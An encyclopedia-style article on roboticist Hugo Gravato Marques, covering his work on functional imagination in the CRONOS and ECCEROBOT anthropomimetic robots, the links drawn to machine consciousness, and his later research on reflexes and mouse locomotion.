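# Hugo Gravato Marques: research on machine imagination, human-like robots and motor development

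## Career, collaborators and basic concepts

Hugo Gravato Marques is a roboticist who studies how robots and animals predict and control their movements. At the University of Essex in the 2000s, Marques worked with the roboticist Owen Holland on robots that try out an action in an internal simulation before carrying it out, an ability they named functional imagination. Marques later worked in Zurich on how reflexes could develop from an animal's muscle twitches. Since 2014 Marques has been at the Champalimaud Foundation, a biomedical foundation in Lisbon.

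The Essex research grew out of machine consciousness, a field in which researchers study whether a machine could be conscious and try to build mechanisms that might make it so. This is why its papers on choosing an arm movement cite philosophers of mind.

### Essex and the CRONOS project

According to Marques's CV on Ciência Vitae, a Portuguese platform for researchers' CVs, Marques first held short research posts in Porto, London and Aveiro, then a fellowship at Essex titled "Automatic concept acquisition in robots" from October 2004 to September 2008. Marques received a PhD in 2010 with the thesis *Architectures for Embodied Imagination*, after moving to Switzerland. Arrabales (2008) listed imagination, consciousness, action selection, philosophy and the history of art among Marques's interests in *Hugo Gravato Marques*, a short profile from Marques's student years.

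When the fellowship began, Holland was already leading CRONOS, a three-year project to build a conscious robot. The robot was also called CRONOS, which stands for "Conscious Robot (Or Near Offer) System", according to the website of its successor project, ECCEROBOT. British sellers put "or near offer" after the price in classified advertisements. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, paid for the project through its Adventure Fund, which it had set up for research with a real chance of failing. CORDIS's *Scientists aim to develop conscious robot* puts the grant at 700,000 euros. Only 13 of almost 700 applications succeeded, according to a news item from the publisher Emerald.

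Holland ran the project from Essex. Tom Troscianko, an expert on primate vision at the University of Bristol, led the team responsible for the visual parts of the robot's "brain". CORDIS reported that the researchers planned to put the robot in complex environments where it would have to imagine itself trying various actions before choosing the best one. Computers would display what was going on inside the machine, and the researchers would search the data for signs of consciousness. Holland warned at the outset of "quite a high risk of failure" but expected the researchers to learn something about human-like vision whatever happened.

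Conscious Robots' project summary, *CRONOS Project*, gives April 2007 as the end date, while Gamez (2008), a member of the Essex team, gives July 2007 in *Progress in machine consciousness*. The project did not produce a conscious robot, and Evans-Pughe (2009) reported in *I think, therefore…* that "no conspicuously conscious form of machine life" had emerged from the laboratories.

Most of the credit for the robot itself belongs to Rob Knight, who built it in 2005. In a statement that accompanies the Science Museum Group's *CRONOS/ECCE1, the first anthropomimetic robot*, Holland called the machine "essentially Rob's creation". He said his own part was limited to having the idea, finding the money and asking Knight whether he could make it.

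Marques worked on the software for controlling CRONOS and for letting it choose its actions by simulating them. Richard Newcombe co-authored much of that work, including a 2007 paper on controlling the robot and a 2008 paper on functional imagination. The simulations ran on SIMNOS, a physics-based computer model of CRONOS. In *Architectures for Functional Imagination*, Holland (2010) described the research with CRONOS and SIMNOS as work by Marques and himself.

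Marques presented the robot result after the grant had run out. Conscious Robots' *13th Finnish Artificial Intelligence Conference (STeP 2008)* (2008) lists the talk in the programme of a Nokia workshop on machine consciousness on 22 August 2008. In the abstract of *An anthropomimetic robot with imagination*, which gives an Essex address, Marques, Knight and colleagues (2008) claimed to have implemented functional imagination on a robot whose structure approached a human's in complexity. Their subtitle was "one step closer to machine consciousness?", but they did not claim that the robot was conscious.

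### Two universities in Zurich

In February 2009 Marques joined the University of Zurich as a postdoctoral researcher in Rolf Pfeifer's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The move coincided with the start of ECCEROBOT, an EU-funded project to improve the CRONOS torso, develop a controller for it and study how human-like cognitive abilities might develop in such a machine. ETF Robotics' *ECCEROBOT* dates the project from January 2009 to December 2011. Holland, by then at the University of Sussex, coordinated it, and the partners included the University of Zurich and the Technical University of Munich. Evans-Pughe reported that the grant was 3 million euros, several times what CRONOS had received. Marques continued to collaborate with Holland and Knight after moving to Zurich, and both co-authored his 2010 paper on ECCE1, the first robot in the ECCEROBOT series.

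Marques held a second post, in mechanical engineering, from 2011 to 2013 at ETH Zurich, which is separate from the University of Zurich. The two appointments overlapped until August 2013. His main collaborator at ETH was Fumiya Iida, who took a doctorate in informatics at the University of Zurich in 2006 and was an assistant professor at ETH from 2009 to 2014 (University of Cambridge, *Fumiya Iida*). Iida and Pfeifer co-authored Marques's 2013 *Biological Cybernetics* article on reflexes. The longer study that followed, *From Spontaneous Motor Activity to Coordinated Behaviour* (Marques, Bharadwaj and Iida, 2014), lists an ETH address.

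The American sleep researcher Mark Blumberg wrote a 2013 article with them in *Current Biology*, "Twitching in sensorimotor development from sleeping rats to robots". Blumberg was interested in infant rats, which twitch constantly in their sleep. These twitches may help shape the developing nervous system.

### Lisbon

The alumni list of the University of Zurich's AI laboratory gives Hugo Gravato Marques's affiliation as the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon, and the CV includes both the robot papers and the Lisbon papers. This is good evidence that they are the work of the same person, although Hugo Marques is a common name in Portugal. Marques joined the foundation as a postdoctoral researcher in January 2014 and worked with the neuroscientist Megan Carey on how mice walk and adapt their walking. After winning a fellowship to study the error signals that drive this kind of learning, Marques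 was principal investigator of the LocoError project from October 2018. An undated staff page on the foundation's website, *Hugo Marques*, gives the job title Education Officer and lists three of the mouse papers.

### Self-models and human-like bodies

A self-model is a system's internal representation of its own body and abilities. Holland was interested in self-models because several writers on consciousness, including the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio, had made something like them central to their theories. If they were right, a robot with a good enough model of itself might have one of the main ingredients of consciousness.

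In *The Anthropomimetic Principle*, Holland and Knight (2006) argued that a robot should have a human-like body if a model of that body is to be the right sort of model, because human consciousness is the only kind about which anyone has reliable information. They offered this argument "for want of any better information", and it is weak. The human case shows that a human body is compatible with consciousness, but not which features of that body matter or whether a very different body would do as well.

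Existing humanoid robots did not meet the requirement. Honda's Asimo, for example, was shaped like a human but had conventional engineering inside. Holland and Knight therefore proposed a new category, the anthropomimetic robot, which copies the body's inner structure (bones, joints, muscles and tendons) as well as its outward shape. The first was CRONOS, whose "muscles" were motors that pulled on elastic cords. Because these cords connected the whole body, a push on the arm also bent the spine.

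Marques and colleagues gave a second, practical reason for building self-models, which does not depend on any theory of consciousness. An agent that can represent its own body can predict the results of its possible actions and choose a good one. They suggested that the self-model at the core of consciousness may have first evolved for a practical role like this. Even if that is wrong, the robot still gets better at choosing actions, so this is a safer basis for a research programme than the hope of a conscious machine.

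### Forward models and functional imagination

The agent needs a forward model, a mechanism that takes a motor command and predicts its consequences. A controller does the reverse, taking a desired result and producing a command. The general idea that the brain uses models to make predictions is old, and Marques and colleagues trace it to Kenneth Craik's 1943 book.

An elastic body makes prediction especially important. When Holland and Knight had their robot repeat an arm movement with a weight in its hand, the same command moved the arm along a different path to a different end point. They concluded that almost any successful movement would require the controller to anticipate the load and cancel its effects in advance. The motors of a stiff industrial arm would overcome most of those effects by force.

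Marques returned to forward models years later, in a study of mice. *A quantitative framework for whole-body coordination* (Machado, Darmohray and colleagues, 2015), on which he was fourth of five authors, analysed film of mutants that lose the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, a part of the brain critical for coordination. These mice are visibly unsteady, but the forward motion of each paw was normal once the team had allowed for the animals' small size and slow pace. Coordination between limbs and across the body was impaired. The nose and tail swung about in a way that the team could reproduce by treating them as passive objects shaken by the hind legs. A healthy mouse apparently predicts these disturbances and compensates for them. The finding is consistent with the theory that the cerebellum provides a forward model, but does not establish it, and the stride analysis included only three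 mutant mice (3,052 strides in total).

A forward model makes predictions, but an agent needs another mechanism to use them. *A Modelling Framework for Functional Imagination*, by Marques, Holland and Newcombe, defines functional imagination as the ability of an embodied agent to simulate its own behaviours, predict their sensory consequences and get some behavioural benefit from doing so. Imagination is "functional" because of this benefit, so a robot that ran simulations but acted as it would have without them would not meet the definition. The paper also proposes five components that such an agent needs.

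### Performing a function and having an experience

The word "imagination" can mislead here because people usually experience something when they imagine, such as a faint picture of sand and water when they imagine a beach. The definition of functional imagination does not mention experience, so a machine could satisfy it without experiencing anything.

Gamez distinguished between several aims in machine consciousness research. Some researchers want machines that show the outward behaviour of conscious beings. Others model the mental abilities that go with consciousness, such as imagination and emotion, or copy a brain architecture that some theory links to consciousness. A last group wants machines that have experiences. Achieving one of these aims does not mean achieving the next. In Gamez's comparison, a computer can model the price of gold without containing any gold, and a simulation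 of fear may likewise contain no fear.

Not everyone accepts such a clear separation. Gamez cites the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued that if robots ever reproduce most human behaviour, we will have to credit them with experience, because we can judge anyone's experience only by their behaviour. Gamez also cites others who suspect there may be no way to tell whether a machine is conscious. That would be a problem for a project like CRONOS, which planned to look for signs of consciousness in the robot's data.

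According to Gamez, CRONOS focused mainly on every aspect of consciousness except outward behaviour, including real experience. Marques's own experiments were much narrower. They modelled imagination, one of the mental abilities associated with consciousness, and tested whether a robot could use it to choose an action.

### From imagining actions to growing reflexes

Marques no longer listed imagination among his interests when he wrote the statement on his University of Zurich page, *Hugo Gravato Marques*. His focus was now self-organisation in mammals, meaning order that arises without a designer, and in particular "the sensorimotor development of the spinal cord".

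The change was gradual, and it can be traced fairly precisely through the twenty student projects in Zurich that Marques's CV on Ciência Vitae lists as supervised or co-supervised by him. The first, in spring 2009, was already about reflexes, in a model of an anthropomimetic robot. One in 2010 dealt with body image and tool use, which is closer to the self-models of the Essex years. In March 2011 a student began work on "Emergence of Reflexive Behaviour from Single Muscle Twitches", and from then on most of the projects listed are about reflexes. Meanwhile, Marques continued the older line of research in papers with Holland. *Functional Embodied Imagination and Episodic Memory*, published in a journal in 2010, discusses how to extend their architectures for imagination to memory of past events.

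The new direction probably had something to do with the difficulty of controlling anthropomimetic robots. A robot gains little from imagining an action it cannot carry out, and Holland and Knight had admitted in 2006 that they were no closer to solving the brain's control problems than when they started. The CRONOS researchers wrote the model of the robot's body, SIMNOS, themselves, and the robot used it to decide how to move. The Zurich work starts with movement. Aimless muscle twitches activate sensors in the muscles, and the resulting patterns of activity set up the connections of the reflexes. Marques and colleagues, whose abstract does not mention imagination or consciousness, then asked whether higher parts of the nervous system could produce coordinated behaviour, such as hopping, by adjusting the strength of those reflexes.

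## The theory of functional imagination and its link to consciousness

### The definition

Marques and Holland used the word "imagination" in a broad sense and a narrow one. *Brain-consistent architecture for imagination* (2024) includes the broad sense among the definitions it collects. In this sense, imagination is the manipulation of information that an agent's sensors do not directly supply. The definition would include a robot that remembered where it had left a cup, and might include one that did arithmetic.

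Functional imagination is much narrower, since the agent must benefit from simulating its own behaviour. Marques and colleagues define this benefit as "an increase in reward or utility achieved by using internal simulation" (quoted in Rockel, 2015, *Probabilistic Online Prediction of Robot Action Results based on Physics Simulation*). An experimenter could therefore test for functional imagination by comparing an agent's average reward with the simulation switched on and off.

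This makes the definition testable. But it also means, oddly, that whether an agent has functional imagination depends partly on its task and surroundings, because the same simulation may help in one place and not in another. In the ordinary sense of the word, someone who daydreams on a train is imagining whether or not it helps them.

In another respect, the definition is close to common usage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers typically distinguish imagining from perceiving, remembering and believing because a person can imagine something without taking it to be true. Similarly, a robot can simulate knocking over a cup without treating the cup as having fallen.

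### The control loop

Vanderelst and Winfield, who used functional imagination in a robot of their own, complained in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017) that cognitive scientists typically take the ability to simulate for granted and leave the underlying processes vague. Anyone who wants to build an imagining robot has to specify those processes. The framework that Marques, Holland and Newcombe proposed in 2008 is meant to do this, with five components and a flow of control between them.

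The procedure they used to have CRONOS knock down an object on a table shows what such an architecture has to do. The robot first tries an arm movement on SIMNOS, inside a simulated copy of its surroundings, while its real arm stays still. The physics software calculates how the elastic body would move and what it would hit. Another program draws the result as an image, and the robot's own visual system determines whether the object has fallen. The robot simulates different movements until one works, then carries out that movement with its real arm.

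The robot's procedure involves at least five tasks: proposing a movement, holding back the real motors, predicting the outcome, judging it and carrying out the chosen movement. These tasks describe what the robot did and may not match the framework's five components one for one.

The program draws the image because the definition requires the agent to predict consequences in terms of its senses. With an image, the robot can judge an imagined outcome using the same vision that it uses for real ones. Without this requirement, the program could have looked up whether the object was still standing, since a physics simulator already stores the position of every simulated object.

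CRONOS acted once it found a suitable movement. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot instead scored every alternative on its list before choosing. Stopping early saves time, but it may leave a robot with a movement that only just works.

### An invented example

Suppose a robot must push a cup at least 8 cm but less than 12 cm. It can push in three ways, and its model predicts that the cup will slide 4, 9 or 15 cm, so it picks the second push. If the model is right, imagining the outcomes first lets the robot succeed every time, whereas a robot that chose at random would succeed one time in three.

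The model doesn't have to be perfect. The predicted slide is 9 cm, and the choice still works if the cup slides up to a third further, to 12 cm. There is less room for error in the other direction, because the robot also fails if the cup slides more than about 11% short. A push with a predicted slide of 10 cm would have been safer, since the prediction could be wrong by almost 20% either way.

If the table is sticky and the cup slides 40% less far than predicted, the three pushes move it 2.4, 5.4 and 9 cm, so the third is the right one. The robot still picks the second and fails every time. It would do better to choose at random. A bad enough model is worse than no model, and a robot that relies on one has lost its functional imagination even though all its software is running as designed.

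### Are the five components necessary and sufficient?

Marques and colleagues say that their five components "may be both necessary and sufficient" for functional imagination. An agent that had all five and still lacked the ability would show that they are not sufficient. The robot at the sticky table looks like a good candidate. Marques and colleagues could reply that a model that predicts this badly doesn't count as a forward model. That would save the claim, but then judging whether an agent had the five components would require knowing both its design and how accurate its predictions were in the place where it had to act.

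An agent that simulates, predicts and benefits without one of the components would be a counterexample to the first half. Part of this half is true by definition, since an agent with no means of prediction can't predict anything. Other parts are open to dispute, such as whether an agent needs its own way of proposing movements. A robot that simulated each of a human operator's suggestions and kept the best would still benefit from its simulations. One could count the operator as part of the system, but this makes the requirement very easy to satisfy.

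Removing the components one at a time to see whether the benefit disappears would show which ones a particular robot relied on. It couldn't show that every possible imagining agent needs them, so the words "may be" suit such a general claim.

*Brain-consistent architecture for imagination* lists more requirements for human imagination, including the ability to store an imagined pattern for later use and to keep track of its "mode" (whether it stands for the past, the future, an intention or another person's point of view). If that is right, an agent could have everything CRONOS needed and still fall well short of human imagination. This doesn't refute Marques and colleagues, because their definition requires none of these abilities.

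They also argued that malfunctions in such an architecture may produce effects that resemble certain human pathologies. A robot that failed to hold back its motors would act out every movement it considered. A robot that lost track of which images came from its simulator might react to an imagined falling cup as if it were real, a little like a person hallucinating. *Brain-consistent architecture for imagination* describes a similar case for memory, in which retrieving a stored pattern with the wrong mode would amount to memory confusion.

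Such resemblances are weak evidence that the brain works in the same way, because many different faults can cause the same behaviour. They would be much more interesting if the model predicted something about patients that its designers didn't know when they built it.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest source is the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that "thought models, or parallels, reality", much as a calculating machine parallels the thing it calculates. Craik's models had to work enough like what they represented to give a prediction, but they did not have to look like it. SIMNOS would therefore fit his account even if it produced no images.

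The emphasis on the senses is closer to the view of the neuroscientist Germund Hesslow, who argued in 2002 that thinking uses the same brain processes as acting and perceiving. When a person thinks of an action, the brain begins it covertly. Associations learned from experience then produce some of the sensory activity that the real action would have caused. This activity can prompt the next covert action, so a person can think through a chain of steps. Marques and colleagues used the overlap between thinking and perceiving to explain why imagining something resembles perceiving it.

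Hesslow thought that association was enough to explain how the prediction happens and that the theory did not need internal models. Marques and colleagues instead treated association as one way of implementing a forward model. A physics-based model has the advantage that it can predict the result of a movement the robot has never made. However, the researchers programmed this model, whereas an animal presumably has to learn its own. The robot therefore shows what an agent can do with a model of its body, but it does little to explain how an animal would acquire one.

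The philosopher Rick Grush connected the two ideas. In his theory, the brain runs a model of the body during movement, because real feedback arrives too late to be of much use, and can also run the same model on its own to produce imagery.

Metzinger and Damasio supplied the link to consciousness. In *Being No One* (2003), Metzinger argued that no self exists, only a model of one that the brain constructs. People feel that they are someone because they can't recognise this model as a model. In *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), Damasio proposed that the brain continuously maps the state of the body, and that consciousness arises when it also represents how an object is affecting that body.

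SIMNOS has something in common with both, since it represents the robot's body and what happens when that body meets an object. But it covers only geometry and dynamics. Damasio's body maps include the internal organs and chemistry that keep an animal alive, and CRONOS had no comparable internal state to regulate. The robot could also use SIMNOS as a tool for the table-top task without taking the model to be itself, in Metzinger's sense.

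### The extension to memory

Holland and Marques presented their proposal to extend the architecture to episodic memory at a 2009 symposium in Arlington, Virginia. The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the term "episodic memory" in 1972. *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future* (McLelland, Schacter and Addis, 2022) explains that Tulving separated general knowledge from the recollection of episodes at a particular time and place, such as one's own graduation.

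Many researchers now think that people remember a past event by assembling the scene from pieces, much as they imagine a scene that has never happened, rather than by playing back a recording. If so, a robot that can simulate what would happen if it pushed a cup already has some of the mechanisms it needs to remember what happened when it pushed one.

To remember an event, though, a robot would need more than a simulator. People who remember an event believe it happened, but a simulation of a falling cup doesn't indicate whether the cup fell yesterday, might fall tomorrow or never existed. The robot would have to store enough about each episode to reconstruct it, and mark the reconstruction as a past event. It would also need some protection against false memories, because a system that fills gaps with plausible physics will produce plausible errors. People form false memories too, so a robot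 that did the same might be a better model of human memory but less reliable about what happened.

### The claim about consciousness

In the opening sentence of the abstract of *Robots with internal models* (2003), Holland and Rod Goodman wrote, "We would like to build a conscious machine". Five years later, Marques and colleagues were much more careful in their abstract for the Nokia workshop in Helsinki, raising the link with consciousness only as a question in the subtitle. According to the programme in Conscious Robots' *Nokia Workshop on Machine Consciousness 2008* (2008), Hesslow chaired their session and gave a talk on whether machines can have qualia, the felt qualities of experience.

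They suggested that the self-model may have evolved for a practical purpose, such as choosing actions. They also wrote that researchers might now use the robot to develop its self-model further "in directions relevant to the emerging discipline of machine consciousness".

A robot can show that a self-model is useful for choosing actions, and the suggestion about evolution would be much less plausible if it weren't. But forward models have other uses, and any of them might have come first. *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition* (2012) mentions two: predicting sensory feedback during fast running, when the nerves are too slow, and telling sensations that an animal causes itself from those caused by the world. *Robots as Powerful Allies for the Study of Embodied Cognition* (2018) notes that even insects have simple forward models, and suggests that these could explain how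 the first internal simulations evolved. This supports a practical origin, but not choosing actions in particular.

Even a correct account of the origin might reveal little about consciousness. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any animal used them to fly, and studying only their warmth would reveal very little about flight. Similarly, whatever makes a self-model conscious, if anything does, may be a later addition that a robot does not need in order to choose arm movements.

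### Simulation without experience

The most direct objection is that simulation doesn't require experience. Rockel applied the definition of functional imagination to a robot waiter, which used a physics simulator to predict, for example, whether an object would topple over on its tray. In *Imagination-Based Artificial Intelligence*, Gan (2025) describes a class of AI systems that use internal simulations to identify what they can do with the things around them, and says they need less data than deep learning and are easier to explain. None of these benefits seems to depend on the machine having experiences.

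*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (Elamrani, 2025) describes two thought experiments that make the objection more general. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that works exactly as a human does but feels nothing. If such a being is possible, the right processing does not guarantee experience. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point by imagining a hundred billion people with radios who copy the organisation of a brain, each playing the part of one neuron. Block thought it implausible that this crowd would have experiences of its own.

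Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, can reasonably reply that describing a zombie doesn't show that one could exist, and that intuitions about a crowd with radios are weak evidence. Most people would find it just as strange that a lump of grey tissue can feel pain if they didn't already know that it does.

But this reply supports the case for CRONOS less than it might seem to. Functionalists care about everything a mental state does. A person's image of a falling cup can lead to worry, a remark, a change of plan or a memory years later, whereas CRONOS's image led only to an arm movement. A committed functionalist can therefore still think that the robot had far too little of the right organisation.

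Hesslow's idea that imagination reuses the machinery of perception leaves open whether a robot that imagines has something like a mental image, because that depends on whether the robot experiences anything when it perceives. Humans have experiences when they see, so it makes sense that they have faint versions of them when they run the same machinery without input. A robot that feels nothing when its camera is pointed at a cup will presumably feel nothing when it processes a simulated picture of one.

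### Consciousness without inner models

A different objection is that it is a mistake to look for consciousness in self-models. According to the sensorimotor theory of the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë, seeing is something people do, and it consists in knowing in practice how sensations change as they move. A person looking at a cup doesn't need a detailed copy of it in the head, because they can look at the cup again. A 2014 symposium at the convention of the AISB, the society whose 2008 meeting had included the framework paper, was titled "Consciousness without inner models".

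If this theory is right, adding SIMNOS to CRONOS did not bring the robot any closer to consciousness. The robot's skill in dealing with real objects would matter more, and CRONOS was very hard to control.

Imagination is hard for the sensorimotor theory to explain, however. Marques and colleagues asked what produces the sensations in imagery when the world isn't providing them. Defenders of the theory can't answer that the cup is there to be looked at again, because there is no cup. They can say that its absence is why imagined cups are so much vaguer than real ones. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why people experience anything at all with their eyes shut, and some kind of inner model is the most natural explanation.

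The two views may also be less opposed than they look. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who contributed to the same symposium, has argued that the brain does have models, which predict how sensations would change if the person acted in various ways. CRONOS got much the same predictions from SIMNOS, but used them only to decide how to move its arm, whereas Seth argues that they help explain why a perceived object seems really present.

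## Tests on robots and robot simulators

### The construction of CRONOS

CRONOS needed good predictions because Knight had copied the features of the human body that robot engineers usually avoid. He moulded the bones by hand from Polymorph, a plastic that softens at 60°C, because the irregular shapes to which tendons attach would have been difficult and expensive to machine. For each muscle, an electric screwdriver motor wound kite line onto a spindle, and the line pulled on a length of rubber shock cord. Holland and Knight put the pull of a standard motor at more than 520 newtons, roughly the weight of a 53 kg person.

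In an ordinary robot arm, a motor in each joint sets the joint's angle, but a motor in CRONOS set only the length of a line. Because cords can only pull, most joints needed opposing muscles, and a joint came to rest where their pulls balanced the load. This is a problem because a load can move a joint even when the motor does not turn. Suppose such a robot is holding its forearm level, with the cord pulling 3 cm from the elbow, and a 1 kg weight is then hung 30 cm from the elbow. The weight adds about 98 newtons to the tension in the cord. If the cord stretches by 1 mm for every 10 newtons, it gets about 1 cm longer and the forearm sags by about 19 degrees.

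CRONOS had this problem all over its body. In 2006, when the robot had one arm, Holland and Knight listed 28 powered degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). In 2008, Marques and colleagues gave a total of 42. The camera was especially unsteady because it sat at the top of this springy structure. This mattered for functional imagination because the robot had to see an object before it could simulate hitting it.

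### Holding an arm still

In 2007, before the imagination experiment, Marques and two colleagues studied the simpler problem of keeping the arm of SIMNOS in position when the load on it changes. They began with two feedforward methods, which send commands without measuring the result. They then added a feedback controller, which measures the error and corrects it. The controller considerably reduced the lasting error, but the arm still oscillated before settling. When they combined the controller with a feedforward element that limited speed, the arm could change posture smoothly and fairly accurately, as long as the load stayed constant.

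This result is modest because the load on an arm changes when it picks things up or puts them down. The tests also took place entirely in simulation, where a controller can get exact joint angles. ECCE1, the rebuilt version of CRONOS, still had no sensors to measure them.

### The table-top experiment

Marques and colleagues reported in 2008 that CRONOS had knocked an object off its base, using SIMNOS to try out movements and its own vision to judge the simulated results. This was a sensible first task for a robot that was so difficult to control. It is much more forgiving than holding a posture, since the arm only has to hit the object hard enough. Their abstract includes no number of trials, success rate or comparison with a robot that acted without simulating.

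Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the simulator gave the robot the benefit that functional imagination requires. The simulator may have reduced failed attempts with the real arm, for example, but to measure that, the researchers would have had to count how many attempts the robot needed when it learned by trial and error.

Holland's comments a few months later are another reason for caution. He told Evans-Pughe that the team had spent most of the project's time on infrastructure, including a way for the robot to look at the world, put things into its internal model and make decisions. He said they had "only just reached that stage", and he still spoke of getting the system to run reliably as a future task. The 2008 result is therefore best read as showing that the whole chain could work, from camera to simulator to arm.

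The result still has some value, because SIMNOS had to be accurate enough for a movement that worked in simulation to work on a real elastic body. A serious error in the model, the vision or the method of choosing movements could have made the movement fail. A failure would have been harder to interpret, because it could have come from any of these.

In their 2008 framework paper, Marques and colleagues outlined a test with nested physics-based models to separate these problems. When the robot is itself a simulation, the experimenters can give it a perfect model of its body and see whether the rest of the architecture works. They can then add errors to the model to find out how much inaccuracy the robot can tolerate. The result with CRONOS matters because such a test cannot show that anyone can build a sufficiently accurate model of a real robot.

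The team also used SIMNOS to look for signs of consciousness. Gamez built a network of simulated neurons to control the model's eye movements, then used the theories of Giulio Tononi, Igor Aleksander and Metzinger to predict which parts of the network would be conscious. Each theory predicted consciousness in some part of the network. Gamez could not say how conscious those parts were, because nobody had calibrated the measures on waking humans. The analysis has little bearing on whether functional imagination involves experience, because the network controlled eye movements and did not choose arm movements.

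### ECCE1 and the case for a human-like body

The ECCEROBOT project focused less on consciousness, but it kept the idea that a robot's body shapes its mind. In *ECCE1*, Marques, Jäntsch and colleagues argued that conventional engineering limits how a robot can interact with its surroundings, and therefore what it can learn and how it can think about them. They expected a human-like body to produce human-like interactions and to need a control system similar to the brain's.

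This is plausible, but testing it would require two robots with different bodies and otherwise similar equipment. In principle, ECCE1 allowed a small version of that test. Its left shoulder had a shoulder blade, a collarbone and a ball-and-socket joint, like a human shoulder, while its right had three ordinary hinges at right angles. Researchers could give both arms the same task and see whether the more human shoulder made a difference.

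Marques and colleagues had no performance data to report. ECCE1 had problems with friction in its joints and where tendons rubbed against its body, and it lacked the force and joint sensors needed to control fast movements. It also had 43 actuators (44 by a later count), too many for one central controller to control directly. The team therefore placed small electronic units around the torso, each controlling two actuators.

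They expected the next robot, ECCE2, to have the missing tension and position sensors and to supply the first experimental data. However, *Toward Anthropomimetic Robotics* (Wittmeier, Alessandro and colleagues, 2013) describes ECCE2 as having a more complex head and neck but no sensors. ECCE3, finished in 2011, had a more detailed spine and a force sensor for each actuator. ECCE4 combined the improvements on a mobile base and had 54 actuators.

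### Building a model of a handmade robot

The project also needed a successor to SIMNOS. Writing out equations for the whole body was not feasible, because muscles crossed several joints and tendons wrapped around bones. The team began developing ECCEOS, a simulator based on Bullet, a physics engine originally made for computer games. ECCEOS could load a robot's design files, but a robot moulded by hand has none, so the researchers had to reconstruct its shape from photographs and laser scans.

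Tests with CALIPER, the simulator the project was using by 2013, showed that such a model can be very inaccurate. Wittmeier and colleagues modelled a test arm with 11 muscles, a ball-and-socket shoulder and a hinged elbow. They measured its parts and checked their models of the motors and springs against real ones. When they gave the real and simulated arms the same muscle settings, the joint angles still differed by an average of 32.9 degrees at the elbow and 35.7 at the shoulder.

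They then used a program to adjust the model. The program randomly changed nine parameters for each muscle, such as its attachment points and springiness, kept the versions that best matched 15 poses of the real arm, and repeated this for 250 generations. The average errors fell to 1.9 degrees at the elbow and 2.5 at the shoulder, and were about as small on a separate set of poses.

This is a large improvement, though the test was fairly easy. The program could adjust 99 numbers, while 15 poses of an arm with four degrees of freedom supply only 60 joint coordinates to match. The separate poses lay between neighbouring poses from the original set, and the arm was motionless in all of them, so the result does not show how well the model would predict a fast swing or a collision. It does suggest that a hand-built model of this kind of robot needs calibration against the real body before it is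 very useful for imagining actions.

### Planning with many simulations

In *GPU-Powered Control of a Compliant Humanoid Robot*, a 2010 ECCEROBOT poster, Alan Diamond, Holland and colleagues proposed planning movements much as CRONOS had, but on a larger scale. The robot would use cameras to build a three-dimensional model of its surroundings in the simulator. It would then test different movements in many parallel copies of the simulation and carry out the best one. They wrote that real-time control would require the simulations to run faster than real time, so they planned to use graphics processors.

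The simulation's speed was a problem. In his 2014 chapter *Robots with internal models*, the roboticist Alan Winfield cited work by Diamond's team in which the internal simulation ran at about a quarter of real-time speed on a workstation. At that speed, the robot needs eight seconds to imagine a two-second reach. Running many simulations at once lets it consider more reaches in those eight seconds but does not shorten the wait. If an object moves in the meantime, it will no longer be where the robot imagined it.

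Wittmeier and colleagues were more optimistic about speed and wrote that Bullet could simulate their robots in real time. But they mentioned using a simulator as an internal model only as a future possibility, and none of the controllers they described searches through simulated movements as CRONOS did.

### Six ways to control the robots

The 2013 paper covers six approaches to control, and Wittmeier and colleagues tested them on very different systems.

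| Approach | Test system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control of single actuators | One actuator on a physical robot, in the force test | Tension rose from 2 to 40 newtons with a rise time of about a third of a second, then stayed close to the target |
| Puller-follower: one motor moves the joint while its opponent keeps the other tendon taut | A single joint, then a system with seven degrees of freedom | Satisfactory after corrections for gravity and for the effects of joints on one another |
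| Computed force: a model of the skeleton works out the force that each muscle needs | The 11-muscle arm, in simulation | Accurate tracking of joint angles |
| Sensorimotor learning from random twitches | A real pendulum with four motors | Reaching error generally fell with practice |
| Reinforcement learning: the controller keeps and combines the muscle patterns that earn rewards | The full ECCE2 torso, in simulation | The hand struck the target in 76% of random trials |
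| Stored experience plus feedback | An arm with seven hinge joints, in simulation | Final error below 1 mm in each direction |

One of the least human-like bodies reached most precisely. The arm that came within a millimetre of its targets had only hinge joints, each with its own pair of motors, which avoided most of the difficulties that make anthropomimetic robots interesting. The simulated torso was much more human-like, with more than 50 degrees of freedom and 36 elastic muscles. Its hand missed about a quarter of the targets and often moved too fast to grasp what it reached. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but the results are what one would expect if human-like features make reaching harder to control.

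Even the 76% is hard to interpret. The researchers wrote rough movement plans by hand, and the learning program combined and improved them. The researchers give no success rate for the handwritten plans, so it isn't clear how much of the final performance came from learning.

The computed-force controller has a different limitation because it requires the angle and speed of each joint. These are easy to obtain in a simulator, but the team had not yet found a way to measure them in a real ball-and-socket shoulder. Without such sensors, they also could not evaluate their control approaches on the full-scale robot. They acknowledged that they had "barely exploited the potential of the anthropomimetic design so far".

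The paper has 17 authors and does not list their individual contributions. Marques is most clearly connected with the pendulum experiment, which used random muscle twitches to discover how each motor affected movement. He was also applying this idea to reflexes. He was first author of the paper on ECCE1 and, according to ECCEROBOT's *File Repository*, a co-author of a paper on CALIPER. The robots were mainly Knight's work, as CRONOS had been, and the project's results as a whole should not be credited to Marques.

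### The cognitive goals

Two of ECCEROBOT's five objectives concerned cognition. The team wanted to use the robot's human-like body to achieve some human-like cognitive characteristics, and to compare the robot's abilities with those of a conventional robot. CORDIS's *Anthropomimetic robot with the inner human body structure and mechanisms* names the EU project RobotCub, which developed the child-sized humanoid iCub, as the source of the comparison.

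Wittmeier and colleagues report no cognitive test and no comparison with iCub, which is understandable because their robot could not reliably reach for a bottle. Without such tests, their results neither support nor refute the hypothesis that a human-like body leads to human-like thinking. The project also set a weak standard for the cognitive characteristics. It planned to verify them by publishing academic papers, but did not specify what the robot would have to do.

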